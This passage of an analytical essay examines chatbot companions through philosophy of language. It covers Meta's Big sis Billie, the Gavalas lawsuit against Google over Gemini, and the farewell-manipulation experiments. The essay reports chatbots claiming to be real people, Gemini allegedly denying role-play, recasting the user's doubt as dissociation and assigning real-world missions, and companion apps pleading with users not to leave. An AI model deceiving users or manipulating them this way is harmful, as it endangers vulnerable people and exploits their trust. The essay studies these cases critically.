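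Roberts developed the view in a 2026 study. According to the University of Exeter's *“Fictional” chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence*, he argues that chatbots are a new kind of fictional character because they are interactive, have no author in the traditional sense and mix the real world with the imaginary one. Part of his evidence is that users have few qualms about wiping a chatbot's memory or switching it off, and don't worry that it gets lonely while they are away. He concludes that "we know that little is at stake, morally speaking". But he warns that a friendly character can talk about current affairs and persuade users of things that are false or unethical.

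Bue's false belief was more basic, since it concerned who was talking to him. The "we" in Roberts's conclusion didn't include him. In *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, Friend and Goffin (2025) criticize the comfort that people draw from such accounts. Critics of empathetic chatbots fear that users who respond to them as real persons will become dependent, open to exploitation or deluded. Fictionalists tend to be less worried, because they think these users are doing something like taking part in an interactive fiction. Friend and Goffin accept that the comparison is insightful but argue that it doesn't resolve the ethical concerns. Bue's death supports their argument, because any protection that make-believe gives users doesn't extend to someone who believes the chatbot is a real person.

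### When only one side is pretending

Voinea and colleagues point out that on Walton's account, a game of make-believe can be private, with rules that only one person recognises. A user who imagines that his bank's chatbot is secretly in love with him is playing such a game, and he deceives nobody. Billie's user, by contrast, did not know that the character was fictional, although Meta did.

The chatbot's position is like that of an actress at a street festival who is playing a lovesick woman and chats in character with an old man who has wandered in. At first he mistakes her act for real, and perhaps nobody is to blame. Then he anxiously asks her whether this is real, and she knows that he isn't playing. If she says yes and writes down an address for him, she is lying to him even if every word is in the script, and the festival no longer excuses her.

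The chatbot gave the same answer, but "lie" is too strong because we can't assume that it knew or intended anything. The case doesn't quite fit Goffman's concept of fabrication either, in which one side manages a scene to mislead the other. But an innocent misunderstanding would probably have ended when Bue asked his question, and this one got worse after he asked.

Meta's part in it is easier to assess, and it is fair to call it deception through indifference. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) describes a stance called strategic pretence, in which a company tries to attract users by suggesting that its AI system is conscious, but doesn't treat this as true and is ready to retract it. The paper compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is talk meant to impress people by someone who doesn't care whether it is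 true. The description fits Meta only loosely, because the company never announced that Billie was a living woman. Still, Meta had a label it could point to and a character that was free to contradict the label, and its standards for staff didn't require accuracy. Perhaps nobody at Meta wanted Bue to believe in Billie, but the company hadn't made sure that he would get a true answer if he asked.

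### The users who know

Many companion users do know that their companion is virtual. Voinea and colleagues quote a woman who compares her chatbot to romance novels, which people read knowing the stories aren't true. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview study, a man describes sending his companion photographs of the terrible staff meals at his job. It replied that it wished it could cook for him. He said they both knew she was virtual, but he was deeply moved and still felt that she existed.

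In that study, several people's companions claimed to be real, and one said its existence was "simply the truth". A user who knows the companion is fictional can enjoy this as something a devoted character would say, but Bue had asked a factual question and took nearly the same words as the answer.

A fictionalist can reply that the theory describes typical users. *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (2026) distinguishes descriptive fictionalism, a claim about what users do, from prescriptive fictionalism, which recommends make-believe as the healthiest way to use such systems. The descriptive theory can tolerate exceptions, and Mallory already allows that some users are deluded. Just as a spectator who climbs on to the stage to save Desdemona doesn't refute a theory of theatre, a man with a damaged memory for what is real doesn't refute this theory of how people use chatbots.

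The reply is sound but incomplete, because interviews suggest that many users don't treat their companions purely as make-believe. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), one Replika user said that he and his companion went for walks in the park all the time, but he clearly separated this "make-believe" world from his real life. Yet about half of the Replika users in the study attributed genuine humanlike qualities to their companions. Most of the others were torn, like the man who loved his companion but was "not ready" to believe that it had thoughts and emotions. Some felt morally responsible for their companions, which is hard to reconcile with Roberts's claim that users know that little is at stake. Because the study was based on interviews, these proportions can't be generalized to all users. *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, which also draws on interviews, finds make-believe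 helpful for interpreting some of what users say, such as the ironic tone in which a user named Tim talked about his companion.

If many users are somewhere between belief and make-believe, a theory of companions should explain what moves them toward one or the other. Fictionalism so far offers little explanation, though *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* suggests that acute distress can make the boundary hard to maintain. Fictionalism also doesn't cover what a company should do about users who believe the companion is real. Meta has billions of users, so even a very rare misunderstanding will affect many people, and Big sis Billie sent invitations without first checking whether users knew she was fictional.

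Prescriptive fictionalism implies that Bue should have treated Billie as a character in a story, but he needed to know that she was one to do that. When he tried to find out, the chatbot told him that she was real.

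## Google's Gemini and Jonathan Gavalas, 2025: a story that assigned real tasks

In August 2025, Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, asked Google's general-purpose assistant Gemini whether he was in a role-playing game. His father alleges that it answered "No". About six weeks later, Gavalas took knives and drove to a storage centre near Miami International Airport to meet a truck that Gemini had told him about. No truck came. He died by suicide on 2 October.

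His father, Joel Gavalas, sued Google and its parent company Alphabet in a federal court in California on 4 March 2026. The complaint runs to 42 pages, according to International Business Times UK. It quotes many of Gemini's messages, but the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* notes that the complaint does not include full transcripts or the context of the messages.

Joel had found the chat log on his son's computer, and it filled some 2,000 printed pages. Julie Jargon reviewed transcripts for a Wall Street Journal article that the Greek newspaper To Vima also published. The Journal also analysed the whole log of 4,732 messages. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, summarises that analysis but gets the date of death wrong, so the smaller details in its summary may also be unreliable. Google has given its side in a public statement, in comments to reporters and in court.

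### From shopping advice to a storage centre in Doral

Gavalas first asked Gemini about shopping, video games and travel. He also told it about his marriage, which was ending. Chow (2026) reports in *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* that he was also facing a charge of domestic violence against his wife, to which he had pleaded not guilty. His father told the Journal that he had no known mental health problems. In the transcripts, Gemini was sympathetic about the marriage, and the conversation then moved on to whether an AI could be sentient.

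According to the complaint, three things changed within four days in August. On the 12th, Gavalas switched on Gemini Live, a voice feature that responds to emotion in the user's voice, and told Gemini it was "way too real". On the 13th, Google gave Gemini a lasting memory of past conversations. On the 15th, he moved to a $250-a-month plan that gave him access to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gizmodo's *Google’s Chatbot Told Man to Give It an Android Body* reports that he had first asked whether the plan would provide "true AI companionship", and that Gemini allegedly encouraged him to upgrade.

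His father alleges that within days Gemini wrote that it was deflecting asteroids from the Earth. Gavalas asked if this was a role-playing experience so realistic that the player wonders whether it is a game. Gemini allegedly replied that it was not and called his question a "classic dissociation response". Soon afterwards it was writing to him as a lover. He named it Xia, and by September it was calling him its husband and king.

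The story then shifted from romance to conspiracy. Gemini told him that federal agents were watching him, that his father was a foreign intelligence asset, and that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was the architect of his pain. It also told him that it needed a body for them to be together. In late September he suddenly quit his job running the daily operations of his father's debt-relief business, although the two had recently talked about opening another office.

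On 29 September Gavalas drove for an hour and a half to a storage centre in Doral, near the airport, where a truck was supposed to bring a humanoid robot. The complaint quotes instructions to destroy the truck and leave no witnesses. According to Beck's *When A.I. Helps Kill*, when Gavalas reported that there was no truck, Gemini allegedly called off the mission, telling him that the Department of Homeland Security had detected him. On 1 October it sent him back for a medical mannequin and gave him a code for the door. The code didn't work, and Gemini declared that mission compromised too.

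The next day the conversation turned to how he could join Xia by dying, which Gemini called "transference". He wrote that he was terrified and that he worried about his family. Gemini mostly reassured him, although the transcripts of that last conversation also include a couple of messages telling him to seek help and giving him a crisis line.

### Who started the story, and who restarted it

Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) quotes the complaint's claim that Gemini adopted a persona that Gavalas "never requested or initiated". Google, however, told Chow that the messages were part of a lengthy fantasy role-play. Google's published statement, *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, doesn't mention role-play. It says that Gemini clarified that it was AI and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline "many times".

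The log contains evidence for both sides. According to NDTV's account of the Journal's analysis, the chatbot cast Gavalas as a spy helping it find its way in the human world. It named real companies and places because he asked for them. It also broke character occasionally, but when it did, he became distressed and quickly steered the conversation back into the fantasy. The Journal counted at least 12 attempts to bring him back to reality and seven mentions of a crisis line.

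| | Complaint | The Journal's reading of the log | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the story began | Gemini took on a persona he hadn't asked for | He named it Xia; it cast him as a spy | Fantasy role-play |
| What Gemini told him about it | "No", it was not role-play | Several times, that it was a language model engaged in role-play | Many times, that it was AI |
| How it went on | Gemini drove him from mission to mission | He often restarted the story and Gemini followed | He told Gemini that it had misinterpreted him |
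| Safeguards | 38 internal flags in five weeks, and no action | At least 12 attempts to return him to reality, seven mentions of a crisis line | Repeated referrals to a crisis line |

Much of both accounts could be true. Gemini could have introduced the asteroids and spies unasked, and Jonathan could still have been the one who brought them back after an interruption. Joel's lawyers chose their quotations to show Gemini introducing these elements, and Google has good reason to emphasize any times Jonathan brought them back.

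The accounts seem to conflict over what Gemini told Gavalas about the story, but it may well have given him both answers, since Replika's Sarai told Chail one day that it was a robot and the next that their love was real. If so, Google's "many times" is true but less reassuring than it sounds, because Gavalas heard both answers from the same source and had to choose between them. Davidson's argument about the actor implies that nothing Gemini said in the chat could prove which answer was in earnest.

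Someone who is playing a game may be annoyed to be told "this is a game," but he learns nothing new and has no reason to panic. If NDTV's description of the interruptions is right, his reaction to the same messages that best support Google's account of the conversation showed that he was no longer playing. In that case, he seems to have restarted the story to get his wife back rather than to continue writing fiction.

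### What an order takes for granted

The invented agents and the invented robot came to seem like facts partly because of what the messages assumed without stating. The conversational score, Lewis's record of where a conversation stands, helps explain this, as it did the force of Sydney's pleas. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), Lewis compares it with the score in baseball. A batter who walks to first base after three balls is wrong, because the rules require four, and his walking there doesn't produce a fourth. But in conversation, a remark can lead hearers to accept the assumption it needs. "Even George Lakoff could win" makes sense only if Lakoff isn't one of the favourites. Hearers who had no view of his chances will normally assume this from then on, which makes the remark acceptable.

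Lewis calls this the rule of accommodation. When someone says something that needs a missing presupposition, the presupposition comes into existence, within certain limits and if nobody objects. A hearer can always object by asking "What do you mean, *even* Lakoff?", but people seldom do.

Gemini's alleged messages presupposed a great deal. When Gavalas sent it a photograph of an SUV's licence plate, it replied that it had traced the plate to a vehicle from the Miami operation, and added, "They have followed you home." Gemini took the agents' existence for granted and told him where they had gone. This gave a part in the plot to a real car outside his house, which he could see from his window.

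Orders are especially likely to lead someone to accept a premise without checking it. We check a statement by asking whether it is true, but when we are given an order, we naturally ask whether to obey it and whether we can. "Intercept the truck" doesn't state that a truck exists, yet a man working out how long the drive will take has already accepted that there will be one.

All of this happens in ordinary fiction too, and does no harm there. A reader of the Holmes stories accommodates a detective in Baker Street without going to look for him. In *Scorekeeping in a Pornographic Language Game* (1999), Rae Langton and Caroline West took up the harder question of how assumptions in a fiction become beliefs about the real world. They asked how pornography could change what its readers believe about women when much of it is fiction and asserts nothing. They answered that readers have to accommodate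 its presuppositions to follow it. A story may make sense only if a woman who refuses doesn't mean it, and a reader who follows the plot has supplied that assumption himself.

Readers might treat the assumption as true only within the story, but they also learn from background that an author offers as fact, like the London of the Holmes stories. Langton and West point out that an author can put falsehoods into this background, or blur the line between background and invention so that readers take some of the invention for fact.

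Gemini's story blurred fact and invention. The storage centre, Joel Gavalas and Sundar Pichai were real, but the robot and Joel's work for a foreign power were invented. Gemini presented all of it with the same confidence, and Jonathan Gavalas could check most of the real details.

This explanation is incomplete, because people can accept something for the sake of a conversation without believing it. Millions of people follow spy stories without suspecting their fathers. The alleged "No" in August would supply much of what is missing. Players in a role-play keep two scores, one of what is true in the story and one of what is true in the world, and they add whatever a character says to the first. If the talk isn't role-play, there is only the score for the world, and every later message about agents and trucks is added to it.

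Even so, we can't tell how much the messages contributed. Three psychiatrists assessed Chail, and a judge weighed their evidence about his mental state. Nobody has published a comparable assessment of Gavalas, and a man who was becoming psychotic for other reasons might have come up with much the same plot from less suggestive messages.

### The building that existed and the truck that didn't

Jay Edelson, the lawyer for Joel Gavalas, told the Journal that the real addresses made the story more believable. If Jonathan had found no building, he might have realised that it was a fantasy. This seems right, but the building was much weaker evidence for the story than it must have seemed to someone standing in front of it. Some invented figures show why.

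Suppose that he had thought it 50% likely that the operation was real. A real operation would certainly have a real building. An invented one would very probably have one too, say nine times in ten, because a language model has read about countless actual businesses. Finding the building should therefore have raised his estimate only a little:

50 / (50 + 45) ≈ 53%

The missing truck was far more informative. If the truck would have appeared four times in five in a real operation and never in an invented one, its absence should have lowered the estimated probability that the operation was real from 53% to about 18%.

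He then received a message saying that Homeland Security had detected him. If he believed it, he would expect an empty road even if the operation was real. Raising the assumed chance of a no-show in a real operation from 20% to 90% brings the estimate back to 50%, so the message cancelled the strong evidence the trip had produced against the story.

A careful reasoner would find the story less credible each time it needed an explanation like this, because agents who can spot a man and divert a truck within the hour are themselves unlikely. Accommodation makes that loss of credibility easy to miss. According to the complaint, Gemini had been writing about federal agents for some time, so their interference with the truck seemed to follow from what was already in the story. Two days later, the failed door code was fitted into the story in the same way.

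If Bue had reached the address Big sis Billie gave him, he would have discovered at once that it was fake. Gavalas twice reached the address Gemini gave him, but he still believed the story because he went back to Gemini to ask what had gone wrong.

Gavalas could still doubt the whole thing, as he had tried to do in August. Under Lewis's rule, a presupposition takes hold only if nobody objects, so hearers can block it by objecting. In Gizmodo's account of the complaint, Gemini told him that his doubt was a dissociation response and that he should overcome the "psychological buffer" that kept him from treating its messages as reality. The word "dissociation" itself presupposes a reality from which he was detaching himself. Anyone who accepts the diagnosis has a reason to distrust every later doubt, including the well-founded ones. Chail's chatbot had only told Chail that he wasn't delusional,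 whereas Gemini allegedly told Gavalas that suspecting a game was the delusion.

### Why the reminders did not last

The Journal counted at least twelve attempts at a reminder in 4,732 messages, or about one for every 394. NDTV reported that Gavalas and Gemini exchanged more than a thousand messages on the busiest day, which would have included two or three reminders at that average rate. A single well-timed message can matter more than a hundred routine ones, but reminders were rare, and the rest of the conversation worked against them.

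The reminder also changed very little of the text the model was working from. A language model bases each reply on the text in front of it, and after a reminder that text contains one message in which Gemini is a language model and a great many in which it is Xia. If the user then writes to Xia as his wife, as though nothing had happened, a reply from Xia is a very likely continuation. The pet names are still in the text, and so is the unfinished errand. Xia has no body yet and the robot hasn't arrived, so it is more or less clear what should happen next in the story.

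Microsoft dealt with Sydney by making testers clear the conversation after a few turns. Google, by contrast, made Gemini's memory automatic and persistent in August 2025. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US policy group, told Chow that this may have been a factor, because safeguards seem to become more fragile as conversations go on. It isn't publicly known how much of Xia this memory carried from one chat into the next. If it carried the names and the mission, opening a new chat would not have cleared the story.

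The reminders also addressed only one of the things that mattered. "I am a large language model, and this is role-play" contradicts the belief that Xia is a conscious being, but it doesn't retract the claims that the SUV belonged to federal agents or that Joel was a spy. Gavalas could have accepted every word of the reminder and still been afraid of the car outside. To undo the story, Gemini would have had to withdraw the particulars one at a time, telling him that there was no robot, that nobody had traced the plate, that his father was only his father, and that he should not go to Doral. Lewis noticed a similar asymmetry in talk about what is possible. A speaker can easily get others to take a far-fetched possibility seriously, but it is much harder to get them to ignore it again.

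A crisis line has the same limitation, because it responds to distress without addressing whether the mission is real. A man who believes that the government is listening may also be unwilling to call a stranger.

According to Google's motion to dismiss the lawsuit, as Beck reports it, Gemini once interrupted more forcefully by trying to end the conversation over concerns for Gavalas's safety, and he replied that it had misinterpreted him. A novelist whose murder scene had set off a filter would say the same, and would often be right. A model can't distinguish the two cases by that reply alone, but Gemini also had the photographs of knives that, according to the complaint, Gavalas had uploaded, along with a video of himself crying and professing his love for Gemini.

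The complaint also alleges that Google's systems put 38 "sensitive query" flags on Gavalas's account in five weeks, and that the company never restricted it. The flags were outside the story, so Xia couldn't answer them or work them into the plot, but they went only to Google and Gavalas never saw them.

### Was it role-play?

Google's description implies that Xia's orders were pretend, like a queen's orders in a play, and that nobody directed Gavalas himself to do anything. Whether that is right depends on which of the four criteria applied to Sydney we use: intention, uptake, commitments or function.

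Google's strongest argument seems to be that Gemini had no intentions. Gemini behaved more purposefully than Sydney. When the robot failed to appear, it proposed a mannequin, and when that failed too, it proposed that Gavalas come to Xia instead. People with intentions keep a goal while changing the means, but so does the writer of an adventure serial, whose hero has to fail a few times before the last episode. Shanahan and colleagues' account of a model playing a part can explain all of this behavior without any wish to send a man to Doral.

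However, this helps Google less than it might seem to, because Searle holds that pretending is itself intentional. A person cannot pretend to be Nixon without intending to. If nothing in Gemini intended to give Gavalas orders, then by the same reasoning nothing in it intended to pretend to give them. A role-play needs at least one player, and Gavalas is the only candidate left.

Gavalas may have been playing in August, when he could still ask whether it was a game. By 1 October he had left his job and twice driven to Doral. Those trips showed how he understood Gemini's messages, just as the replies of Clark's merchants showed how they understood a question. Uptake alone can't create a directive where there was none, for the reasons discussed with Kukla's factory manager. But these messages were already imperatives that named a place, and when he reported back, Gemini treated his reports as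 news from the field and issued further instructions. "I'm at the storage centre" could also be a line in a story, but a person running a game who had seen the photographs would probably have stopped it to find out whether he was really there.

Assigning a real task also creates commitments. Anyone who sends a man to fetch a robot vouches that it will be there and owes him an explanation if it isn't. Gemini explained the missing truck and the useless code and released Gavalas from both tasks, but its explanations were more fiction, while the consequences for him were real. Chow reports that in September he had made an agreement with prosecutors, who would drop the domestic violence charge if he met conditions that included staying away from weapons. The complaint alleges that over the following weeks Gemini pushed him to buy guns illegally. Following such an order in a game would endanger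 only the player's character, but here it would have put Gavalas's own freedom at risk.

Gemini's messages raise a difficulty that companion apps don't. On Replika or Character.AI, a line of dialogue is, by default, meant to be enjoyed as dialogue. Gemini is an assistant, and much of its work is telling people what to do, such as which laptop to buy, how to word a letter, or where to change trains. Gavalas had used it for this kind of help. An assistant gives an address so that the user can go there. The address in Doral came from the same product as the travel advice, and nothing about it showed that it was only meant to be imagined.

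The complaint's theory is that Google favoured following instructions and staying in character over safety. If that is right, the missions were a by-product of training a model to keep a story going. The theory is untested, and Google holds most of the evidence for or against it. The case does not show that Google intended to send people to warehouses.

"Fantasy role-play" may accurately describe how Gemini came to write what it wrote, and possibly how the conversation began. But it doesn't describe 29 September well, when Gavalas had knives in his car and was waiting for a truck, and Gemini could neither play a game nor be in earnest.

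### The lawsuit

Google asked the court in mid-May 2026 to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026), the company argues that the complaint is framed around the chatbot's design but is really based on what the chatbot wrote. Google says such claims have consistently failed under product liability law because courts want to avoid the difficult First Amendment questions raised by applying rules made for tangible products to ideas and their effect on listeners. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google also argues the claims have no basis under California's unfair competition law.

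The motion challenges the distinction between design and content that let Garcia's case continue, when the Florida judge allowed her product claims so far as they concerned the app's design. Parts of Joel's complaint fit that distinction well. Whether 38 flags should have led somebody to restrict an account doesn't depend on what any one message meant, and neither does the complaint about a memory feature that is on by default. The missions are harder to fit because the harm came from the content of the instructions, which a court can hardly discuss without discussing words.

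The label "role-play" could also matter here. If Xia's messages were scenes in a story, they resemble the novels and games that courts already protect, but the resemblance is weaker if they were orders to a particular man to go to a particular building. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told the Miami Herald that no earlier rulings set out how chatbot developers should design their products, warn their customers or react to troubling conversations. She said a court will eventually have to decide whether the companies owe users a duty to protect them. Google has meanwhile announced better detection of distress. When Beck wrote about the motion to dismiss, the judge had not yet ruled on it.

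## The farewell experiments: do pleas made in character change what users do?

People will keep arguing about how much Gemini's messages affected Jonathan Gavalas, because nobody can repeat his last weeks with a blander chatbot. For smaller acts, researchers can measure the effect of a character's words by randomly assigning some people to receive a plea and others a plain goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a project that did this when users said goodbye to a companion.

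Julian De Freitas, who studies consumers and AI at Harvard Business School, released the work as a preprint in 2025 with his colleagues Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) reports that they chose to study goodbyes because a goodbye shows very clearly that the user wants to leave. On three apps whose records the team examined, nearly a quarter of users said they were leaving, and they did so more often after longer conversations.

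### Twelve hundred goodbyes

The team first tested six companion apps, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to simulate the user. After GPT-4o and a companion had chatted for four exchanges, the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies per app, 1,200 in all, and started a new conversation or account each time so that no companion could draw on an earlier conversation. Two researchers sorted the replies by hand and agreed almost perfectly.

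They judged 59% of the replies on PolyBuzz manipulative, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. They found none on Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The overall figure of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the figure to 31%. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette, in *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), that the number was much larger than anyone on the team had expected.

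The researchers named six tactics after the kind of pressure involved. The last column below sorts them by speech act instead.

| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies | Example | What the words are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | 34% | "You're leaving already?" | A question, used to protest |
| Emotional neglect | 21% | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | A request, with an expression of desire |
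| Emotional pressure to respond | 20% | "You're just going to leave?" | A question, used as a reproach |
| Fear of missing out | 16% | "I want to say one more thing" | An expression of desire |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 13% | The character grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going" | A narrated action, with a prohibition |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | The character carries on as if the user had not mentioned leaving | None of these |

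The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

The character asks the user outright to stay only in the example of emotional neglect. The fear-of-missing-out line resembles "I want you here with me tonight", but the character wants to do something itself, namely say one more thing. Searle's first condition for a request is that it concerns a future act by the hearer. The line meets this condition only by implication, because the user has to stay for the character to say anything more.

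The audit shows that such replies are common, but not why. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the team picked popular characters at random, and users may have written some of them to be clingy. The differences between apps could therefore reflect the characters as well as the companies' choices. De Freitas and his colleagues leave open whether the replies come from training, from developers' instructions or from something nobody planned. In the Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app?* (2025), De Freitas acknowledged that companies might not be aware of the specific forms these techniques take. By the function test applied to Sydney, the replies would be real bids for the user's time if training favoured them because they kept people talking. The audit is consistent with that explanation but can't confirm it.

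### Fifteen minutes with Jessie

For the main experiment, the team recruited 1,178 American adults online and analysed the results of 1,161. Each spent 15 minutes with Jessie, a chatbot the team had built on GPT-4 to talk like a companion app. A pop-up then said the required time was over and offered a choice of three farewells. Jessie answered with one of six fixed messages, randomly selected. Five of the messages each used one tactic from the audit (the team left out the tactic of ignoring the goodbye), and the control message wished the participant a calm and peaceful day.

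An "End Conversation" button appeared after Jessie's answer, and participants could click it or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The team paid them for the extra time but told them only afterwards, so that nobody would stay for the money. The team measured how long they stayed, how many messages they sent and how many words they wrote.

| Jessie's answer | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Effect on time (d) |
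|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | – |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| Premature exit | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 0.52 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 1.02 |

The last column gives Cohen's d, the difference from the control group measured in standard deviations. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. All five tactics made people stay longer, send more messages and write more words, and each of these differences is very unlikely to be due to chance.

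The team's headline figure, that the tactics raise engagement by up to 14 times, sounds more dramatic than the averages behind it. People who got a plain goodbye wrote almost nothing, so three or four messages from the others were many times as much. The strongest tactic kept people about 80 seconds longer on average, but individual stays varied widely. In the restraint group the standard deviation was 125 seconds, twice the average stay, which means most people left quickly and a few stayed for many minutes.

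Of the five tactics, "Please don't leave, I need you!" is the most explicit request, but it kept people in the conversation for the shortest time. The promise of one more thing contains no explicit request, and people stayed more than twice as long after it. How explicitly a message asked people to stay was evidently a poor guide to how long they stayed, although with only one wording for each tactic, some of the difference may come from the particular sentences.

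### What people wrote back

The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after Jessie's answer, 50 for each tactic. In three quarters of them, the participant said again that they were leaving. Much of the extra engagement therefore consisted of repeated goodbyes.

Many participants replied to Jessie as people do when a friend begs them to stay, declining but softening the refusal. More than half of those who answered the neglect message were polite. One told Jessie, "You have been more than enough", and another, whose arm Jessie had supposedly grabbed, suggested "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Others pushed back, most often in the restraint group, where about a third reacted negatively and one asked whether Jessie was threatening them. After the fear-of-missing-out message, everybody whose conversation the team coded showed curiosity, typically by asking what Jessie wanted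 to say.

Participants then rated how much anger, curiosity, guilt and enjoyment they had felt just after Jessie's answer. The team used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which tests whether a feeling statistically accounts for part of an effect. Curiosity partly accounted for the longer stays after the fear-of-missing-out message. Anger helped explain why people in all five groups wrote more, but not why they stayed longer, which is consistent with people sending short, irritated replies. Neither guilt nor enjoyment accounted for any of the effects.

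The evidence about feelings is weaker than the evidence about behaviour. The messages were randomly assigned, but people's anger and curiosity were not, and people rated their feelings only after the chat had ended. Someone who had just spent five minutes asking Jessie questions might well conclude that they had been curious. The guilt result is also hard to reconcile with how much people reassured Jessie. Perhaps they were polite out of habit.

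In a further experiment, 1,160 people from a nationally representative American sample chatted with Jessie for either 5 or 15 minutes and then got either the plain goodbye or the fear-of-missing-out message. The message again kept people longer, and the length of the earlier chat made no difference. Curiosity rose from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment did not change. This is good evidence that this kind of message works without an established relationship. It is little evidence about "I need you", which the team did not include in this experiment and which might depend much more on who is asking.

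### They knew it was an AI

The researchers told participants beforehand that they would be talking to an AI companion, so nobody was in Bue's position, but the pleas still changed what people did. This fits what Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Karpas. She said that almost all users realise they are talking to a chatbot, but that knowing it doesn't change how the brain responds.

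These results are compatible with the view that a plea has no directive force when the hearer knows it is fiction. The experiment measured reactions, and people can react to a plea without having been asked for anything. A philosopher who thinks that Jessie only pretended to ask can therefore accept every number in the table. But the results do undermine an inference people might draw from that view, that a pretended plea is harmless because it isn't a real one.

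For two more reasons, the results don't settle how people respond to pleas they know are fictional. Participants knew that Jessie was a program, but nobody told them that it was playing a role, so some may have thought it sincerely wanted company. Also, someone who types "Sure, what is it?" may be playing along with a character, obliging a machine or curious about what comes next, and measuring time doesn't distinguish these motives. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could tell half the participants that Jessie's lines came from a scripted character, or could have Jessie ask for something that makes sense only in real life, such as fetching an object from another room.

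The restraint message comes closest to such a test because no participant can have believed that a hand had actually closed on their arm. Participants who saw it still stayed about four times as long as the control group, although some stayed to object.

The requested act was also tiny. Participants gave up almost nothing by staying another minute with Jessie, since they were at a screen doing paid work and had nowhere in particular to go. They hadn't even decided to leave by themselves, because the pop-up had told them to say goodbye. The experiment establishes that a character's words can cause behaviour in people who know what they are talking to. But these 80 seconds don't justify conclusions about a man who leaves for the station with a suitcase. How far the effect extends to acts that require sacrifice or involve danger is unknown, and no ethics board would approve a direct test.

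### When the user has known the character for months

Fifteen minutes gives a user little time to form a relationship with a companion. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, predicts that pleas will work better on people who are attached to a companion. He argues that a companion that seems distressed appeals to the user's urge to look after others, so leaving means both giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who appears to need them. He cites earlier research in which Replika users said they felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member.

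This is plausible, but the experiments with Jessie don't support it yet. If the messages worked through the urge to give care, "I need you" should have been among the stronger ones, and guilt should have explained some of its effect. Neither was true. De Freitas can reply that guilt requires closeness, which strangers don't have, and he presents the idea as a prediction for others to test.

Interviews suggest what such a test might find. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, a woman who had decided to delete Replika after an exam said that its farewell made her second-guess everything. Another woman tried to end things with a possessive character that another user had based on a mentally ill figure from a book. The character threatened suicide, which she said scared her a lot even though she knew it wasn't a real person. Both women still left. The study had only 16 participants, some of whom the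 researchers found through public posts about AI relationships, so it can't show how often such pleas occur or whether they delay people. Chat logs provide similar evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) finds that conversations run more than twice as long after romantic messages, but this correlation doesn't show that the messages cause the extra length.

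All the experimental evidence comes from De Freitas's team, which repeated its own result for the fear-of-missing-out message. Related research from 2026 includes *Playing Games with My Heart*, which found many manipulative design features in the interfaces of five companion apps but did not test farewells. In June 2026 De Freitas still cited the farewell study as a preprint.

### What the tactics cost a company

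After the Jessie experiment, a participant posted a screenshot of the farewell on Reddit, and others called their own versions clingy, whiny or possessive. This prompted the team to study how such messages affect a company's reputation. It showed 1,137 people a short exchange on an invented app called Companiona and asked them to rate how they would respond on scales from 0 to 100.

Intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after emotional neglect and 74 after restraint. Both tactics also made people more inclined to warn others about the app and to say that the company deserved to be sued. Emotional pressure to respond had smaller effects of the same kind, but did not make people more inclined to say the company should be sued. Participants were answering about an imaginary product after reading only a few lines, so their answers may overstate how many customers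 would really leave.

The fear-of-missing-out message did not significantly worsen any of these ratings. De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation, though in his own data readers did rate the message as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. They didn't seem to hold it against the company. In April 2026 he added that curiosity is less likely to make people stay if they perceive a manipulative intent, so noticing the manipulation offers some protection. But a company that dropped only the messages its customers complain about would remove "Please don't leave, I need you!" and keep the fear-of-missing-out message, which made people stay longest.

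## Chat logs of 19 users: how the line between story and belief fades

The chats in the farewell experiments lasted only minutes. Frame decay takes longer, so studying it requires logs of chatbot conversations that went on for weeks or months. The Gavalas log is one, but a single case can't show what is typical. In March 2026 Jared Moore, a doctoral student at Stanford, and his colleagues released an analysis of 19 users' logs, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*.

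### Nineteen people and 391,562 messages

The team looked for people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some answered an online survey between September 2025 and January 2026 and uploaded their chats. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people with such experiences. The team left out logs in other languages and files it had trouble reading. It also kept only logs with signs of delusion, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often chatbot use leads to delusional thinking.

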